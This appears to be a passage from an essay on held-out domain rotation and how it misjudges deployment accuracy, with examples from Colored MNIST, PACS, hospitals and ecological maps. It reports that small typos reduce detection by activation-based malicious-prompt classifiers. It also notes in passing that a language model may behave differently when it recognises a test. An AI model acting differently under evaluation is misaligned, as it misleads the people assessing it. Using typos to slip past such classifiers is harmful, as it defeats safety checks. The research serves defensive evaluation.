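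Colored MNIST makes the first failure easy to calculate. A network that uses only digit shape is right 75 percent of the time. The usual version has three domains, called +90%, +80% and −90%, in which ink colour agrees with the label in 90, 80 and 10 percent of images respectively.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) ran the rotation on these domains in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. The table compares ERM with ARM, which adapts a network to unlabelled test images, and their own method, TCRI, which tries to keep only features whose link to the label is the same in every domain. The second column assumes training domains of equal size.

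| Held-out domain | Colour agrees with label in training | ERM | ARM | TCRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 45% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| +80% | 50% | 72.8% | 74.5% | 60.1% |
| −90% | 85% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 53.0% |
| Average | | 51.5% | 55.6% | 55.9% |

In the first two folds, colour is nearly useless for predicting the label in training, so ERM learns shape and reaches close to 75 percent accuracy. In the third, colour predicts the training labels correctly more often than shape does, so ERM relies on colour. It then gets only 10 percent of the test images right, because colour agrees with the label in only 10 percent of them.

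Now suppose the developer never collected the −90% domain. A network that classifies by colour scores 90 percent when +90% is held out and 80 percent when +80% is held out, for an average of 85 percent. A network that uses only shape averages 75 percent, so the developer would choose the colour network. If the colour correlation reverses in deployment, as in the −90% domain, that network gets 10 percent right. Collecting more domains like the first two would make the 85 percent estimate more precise without making it a better prediction of deployment accuracy.

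The average can hide the problem even when the rotation includes the third domain. ARM and TCRI have almost the same average, but on their worst folds ARM scores 10.2 percent and TCRI scores 53.0 percent. TCRI's result is only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50 percent.

Salaudeen and Koyejo also built a version from real images, using a method developers can copy. They divided the PACS classes into urban ones, such as houses and guitars, and non-urban ones, such as giraffes. One domain combined urban cartoons with non-urban paintings, a second did the reverse, and a third contained ordinary photographs. ERM scored 97.6 percent on the photographs but 31.2 and 42.8 percent on the two mixed domains, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

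A developer with two hospitals can do the same by training on ill patients from A and healthy patients from B, then testing on the opposite combination. A collapse in accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the look of each hospital's films. This test exaggerates the danger, because few real deployments reverse a correlation completely. It also misses any shortcut that both hospitals share, such as the chest tube in treated patients. The developer needs films of untreated patients to expose that shortcut.

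### Deployment varies in a way that no fold does

Held-out domain rotation can only reveal a model's sensitivity to things that differ between the domains. If all ten hospitals use the same image-processing software, no fold shows how the model will perform after that software is updated.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) examined one such source of variation, ordinary typing errors. They used 29 public datasets and, as in Fomin's earlier study, classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. They added about three small typos to each message, which rarely changed how the language model understood the request. At a threshold allowing 1 percent false alarms, a classifier that read the activations at the end of the message caught 97.4 percent of malicious prompts without the added typos and 85.4 percent with them.

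That 12-point drop comes from ordinary cross-validation, so it doesn't show what a rotation would miss. But David and colleagues also added the typing slips to seven held-out datasets in a rotation. Average detection fell only from 38.9 to 35.4 percent, partly because the classifier already caught almost nothing on some of them. On the two datasets where it worked best, detection fell from 93.5 to 85.4 percent, which more than doubled the share of missed attacks, and from 82.4 to 71.2 percent. The clean rotation scores therefore overestimated detection of badly typed messages by 8 to 11 points on these two datasets.

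This is moderate evidence for the problem. The unfamiliar datasets did far more damage than the typing errors, and the rotation detected that damage. The typing errors were also a stress test, and David and colleagues don't claim that real users make this particular combination of errors. Some of the datasets probably contained typing errors already.

Their most successful remedy shows why the two kinds of shift should be tested together. The effect of a typing error on the activations fades over about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so David and colleagues added a short fixed text after each message and read the activations at the end of that text. In ordinary cross-validation, this cut the loss from typing errors from 12.0 points to 0.6. In the held-out domain rotation, the loss was 4.5 points with the remedy and 3.5 without it. The remedy was still useful because it raised detection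 on clean messages from 38.9 to 47.2 percent, but it no longer reduced the loss from typing errors.

A developer can check for shifts that the rotation misses by listing the ways deployment will differ from all the collected data, such as language, software version or year, and applying each change to every held-out fold. Some changes are hard to imitate. For example, if a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rotation can't reveal that, because every fold is a test.

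### Pretraining covered the held-out domain

A held-out domain may be absent from the fine-tuning data but present in the pretraining data, as drawings were for CLIP before the LAION-Natural experiments removed them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs of this in the standard image collections. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In one version they trained only the final layer, so all the features came from pretraining, and in the other they retrained the entire network on the training domains.

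| Held-out domain | Final layer only | Entire network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Letting the network learn new features from paintings, cartoons and sketches added nothing on photographs. The 97 percent measures what the network learned from ImageNet, although readers of the benchmark would take it as evidence that training on three art styles generalises to photographs. On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, learning new features from the training domains added 31 points.

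Yu and colleagues attribute the success of the frozen features to leaked information about the test domain. Another possibility is that retraining the network damages good features, in which case frozen features could do better even on a domain that pretraining had never covered. Pretraining labels do seem to matter. When Yu and colleagues used MoCo-v2, which pretrains without labels, training only the final layer scored 43.4 percent on Office-Home, while retraining the entire network scored 57.3 percent. Frozen features no longer had an advantage, but accuracy was also much lower, so label-free features may need more adjustment before a final layer can use them.

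If users will submit ordinary photographs, pretraining will help in deployment too, and 97 percent is a fair estimate. The forecast is too high when pretraining covered the held-out domain better than the deployment domain. This could happen if a developer holds out a public X-ray collection that was on the web for years, then deploys the classifier at a hospital whose X-rays have never left its archive.

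Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods with label-free pretraining or no pretraining, which is sensible for measuring what a training method contributes. A developer who wants to forecast deployment should instead keep the pretrained weights that the product will use and change the test data, by holding out private films or films made after pretraining ended. Comparing the frozen network with the retrained one is still a useful way to find folds that pretraining may have made easy, and it takes little compute.

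### One rotation both chooses the model and scores it

Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of settings that would all be equally accurate at new hospitals. Each combination's rotation average is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 averages will then be about 3.7 points too high, because the expected maximum of 20 independent normal errors is 1.87 standard deviations. With 100 combinations, the excess is about 5 points. Only errors that differ between combinations contribute to this excess. A hospital with unusually poor films lowers every average and doesn't affect the choice.

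The excess can be much larger when settings affect how a network uses a shortcut, as they did for IRM in DomainBed. On the −90% domain of Colored MNIST alone, IRM scored 10.0 percent when Salaudeen and Koyejo chose its settings using the training domains, and 51.0 percent when they used data from the −90% domain.

A partial remedy is to choose one set of settings for several held-out domains, since settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit several. Yu and colleagues tested this on three domains of DomainNet. Choosing separate settings on each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.82 points over choosing them on the training domains. Choosing one set for all three test domains reduced this advantage to 0.53 points. On three domains of NICO++, which groups photographs by their surroundings, the advantage fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points.

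Choosing a model and scoring it on separate domains removes the excess, as does the nested rotation that Leinonen and colleagues suggest. But separate domains don't guarantee a good choice. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) used tissue slides from five hospitals, three for training, one for choosing a model and one for the final test. Networks' accuracy at the last two hospitals, measured after each pass through the training data, showed essentially no correlation. On a version of Colored MNIST, the same correlation ranged from 0.98 for one method to 0.31 for DANN. A developer with only one spare hospital should probably use it to measure the model, since it may be of little use for choosing one.

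### Three or four folds cannot rank methods

In DomainBed's rotation on PACS, ERM scored 88.1 percent on art paintings, 78.0 on cartoons, 97.8 on photographs and 79.1 on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average of 85.7 percent with a standard error of 0.5. They calculated that error from three repeats of the study on the same four styles, so it measures only how much the average varies between runs on those styles. If the four styles were random draws from a population of styles, the 95 percent interval for average accuracy across that population would extend about 15 points above and below the reported average.

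Comparing two methods on the same domains is easier, because a hard domain usually lowers both scores. What matters is how much the difference between the methods varies from domain to domain. If that difference has a standard deviation of $s$ over $K$ domains, the 95 percent interval for its average extends

$$\pm\, t_{K-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as $K$ shrinks. The table uses $s = 3$ points.

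| Held-out domains | Multiplier | Interval around the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±7.5 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | ±4.8 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±2.1 points |
| 30 | 2.05 | ±1.1 points |

These intervals are approximate because the training sets in a rotation overlap. Even so, a developer would need nearly 40 domains to establish a difference of one point, and many methods in DomainBed differ by less than that. On Salaudeen and Koyejo's rebuilt PACS domains, group DRO beats ERM by 1.3 points on average. The differences on the three folds are +6.5, −0.7 and −1.9 points, which give an interval from about −10 to +13, so either method could be much better.

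Which domain is harder can depend on how the model is trained. In the tissue study by Galstyan and colleagues, a network trained from scratch with ERM did worse at the test hospital than at the validation hospital, with errors of 28.7 and 16.4 percent. When they trained only a final layer on frozen pretrained features, the model did better at the test hospital, with errors of 7.7 percent there and 13.8 percent at the validation hospital.

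More folds make the average more reliable, but a single fold can still be very misleading. David and colleagues compared five classifier designs by holding out each of their 29 datasets in turn. Overall accuracy ranged only from 77.5 to 82.1 percent. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on software agents, the simplest design caught every attack, while the design with the highest overall accuracy caught 6.6 percent. On a set of harmless requests to use tools, the simplest design was right 7.3 percent of the time, and the design with the highest overall accuracy was right 99.9 percent of the time. The simplest design had probably learned to treat most text about tools as an attack. A researcher who held out only one of these two datasets would have found a gap of more than 90 points between the designs, and the dataset chosen would have determined which design looked better.

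With three or four domains, a rotation can reveal large failures but can't reliably rank methods that score within a few points of each other. Researchers can get more folds by combining several collections, provided they report the differences for each fold.

### Folds that are too close or too far away

The remaining two failures depend on how far the held-out domain is from the training domains. If it is nearly a copy of one of them, the rotation overestimates performance in deployment. If deployment lies between the training domains, the rotation underestimates performance, because it tests the model on data further from its training data than the deployment data will be. Ecologists have debated both problems at length in work on maps.

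In a typical mapping study, researchers measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a few hundred sites, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and apply the model to every cell of a map. Ordinary cross-validation holds out sites at random, so many test sites have a training site nearby. *Spatial cross-validation* holds out whole blocks of land or removes all training sites within some distance of the test site. The block version amounts to a held-out domain rotation in which each block is a domain.

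The choice of evaluation method can change how accurate a map appears. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of nematodes (tiny worms) that had an $R^2$ of 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For a biomass map of central Africa, $R^2$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation. Critics of random cross-validation concluded that many published maps were much worse than they appeared.

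In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) tested this conclusion in a setting where they could calculate the true error. They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 sites, trained a model on them, and compared each method's estimate with the model's true error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

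| Sampling pattern | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Random sites | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Clusters of sites | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |

When training sites are spread over the whole study area, almost every cell of the map has one nearby. Spatial cross-validation removes those nearby sites from training, so it tests a harder task than filling in the map. One of the two spatial methods excluded all sites within 350 kilometres of the test site. For a test site near the centre, that circle covers a quarter of the study area, so this method's severe overestimate of the error is not surprising.

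Random cross-validation is too optimistic when sites are clustered, because each test site has close neighbours in the training data but most of the map does not. Rotating the held-out domain has the same weakness when some domains are closely related. If three of ten hospitals belong to one network and share scanners, software and radiologists, holding out one of them leaves two near-copies in the training data. Domains built by a single team can also be near-copies, as the five simulated websites in the PolicyGuard study may have been.

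Holding out a whole group can still leave very similar examples in the training data. Suppose a materials scientist holds out every compound that contains manganese, to test predictions for an unfamiliar element. The training data may still include similar compounds of chromium and iron, manganese's neighbours in the periodic table. If those compounds behave much like the held-out ones, the model only has to interpolate, and a good score is weak evidence that it will predict well for an element unlike any in the data.

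Wadoux and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate map accuracy from a *probability sample*, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) agree that this works but find it hard to imagine anyone collecting such a sample on the ground for the whole world. Existing global data are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those regions around heavily studied places. Meyer and Pebesma argue that cross-validation should instead recreate the situations in which the model will make predictions, including the distances to the nearest training data. This is impossible if the data don't contain such distances. For example, sites from a single cluster can't be used to test how accurate predictions are 2,000 kilometres away.

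Linnenbrink and colleagues develop this idea with two curves. Let $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ be the share of places on the map that have a training site within distance $r$, and let $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ be the share of held-out sites that have a remaining training site within distance $r$. The mismatch between them is the Wasserstein distance

$$W = \int_0^\infty \left| G_{\text{use}}(r) - G_{\text{test}}(r) \right| dr$$

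Their preferred method chooses folds that bring the two curves close together. The folds resemble random ones when the sites cover the map evenly, and whole regions when the model must predict far from its data.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, and the matched folds gave reliable estimates for three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict for an entirely new region, and all three kinds of cross-validation, including the spatial one, were too optimistic because no fold was as unfamiliar as that region. The estimates improved when they left out the parts of the map whose satellite and climate data were too unlike the training data. Linnenbrink helped develop the matching method, and this test covers one variable in one area, so it is better evidence for the principle than for the particular algorithm.

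The end angles were again the hardest in DomainBed's version of the rotated digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average error for ERM of about 2 percent over the six angles from 0 to 75 degrees. On the middle four, the average was only 1 percent. If users will submit digits only at angles within this range, the two folds that hold out the end angles test unnecessary extrapolation, and including them doubles the estimated error. The middle folds may also be slightly pessimistic. When 30 degrees is held out, the nearest training angle is 15 degrees away, but if the model is trained on all six angles, any digit within the range is at most 7.5 degrees from a training angle.

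### A procedure for running and reading a rotation

The best remedy is a random sample from the place of use, and both sides of the mapping debate agree on this. A company could draw ten hospitals at random from its list of future customers and label some films from each. When that isn't possible, the following steps limit the error.

1. **Group related domains before holding any out.** Hospitals that share a network, a scanner supplier or patients should leave the training data together, as should datasets with a common template or author. Grouping reduces the number of folds and so widens the intervals. Ten hospitals that form four groups support only a four-fold comparison, however many films they contribute.

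2. **Measure how far each fold is from the remaining training data, and how far deployment is.** This takes some unlabelled films from future users and a network that turns films into features. Suppose the four held-out groups lie at distances 3, 4, 4 and 5 from their nearest training group, while films from four future clinics lie at 1, 1, 2 and 4 from theirs. Pairing the sorted distances gives gaps of 2, 3, 2 and 1, so $W$ is 2. Every gap points the same way, and the rotation is probably too pessimistic. A clinic at distance 9 would be beyond anything the folds tested, and the developer should collect data there before making a forecast.

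3. **Keep one domain untouched until the end.** The developer should pick it before any training, preferably for its likeness to deployment, and use it once, after fixing every setting. A score far below those of the other folds suggests that the choice of settings inflated them, though one domain may also just be hard. If the developer changes the model in response, the domain becomes part of the selection and the next version needs another one.

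4. **Report every fold,** with its size, its distance from the training data and its score.

The film features in the second step don't show what threshold a hospital uses to diagnose pneumonia. Two hospitals with identical-looking films can use different thresholds, and only labels from the new hospital reveal the difference. Linnenbrink and colleagues make the same point about maps, where a new region may look familiar in the satellite data but follow different ecological relationships.

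Galstyan and colleagues offer a way to find out why a fold scores poorly. The developer keeps the network's features fixed and fits a new final layer with labels from the held-out domain. If the error stays high, the features lack the necessary information, and the network probably needs broader training data. If the error drops sharply, the features are adequate, and a small labelled sample from each new site may be enough. At their test hospital, the network with frozen features had an error of 7.7 percent, and they estimate that the best final layer would have lowered it to 6.2 percent.
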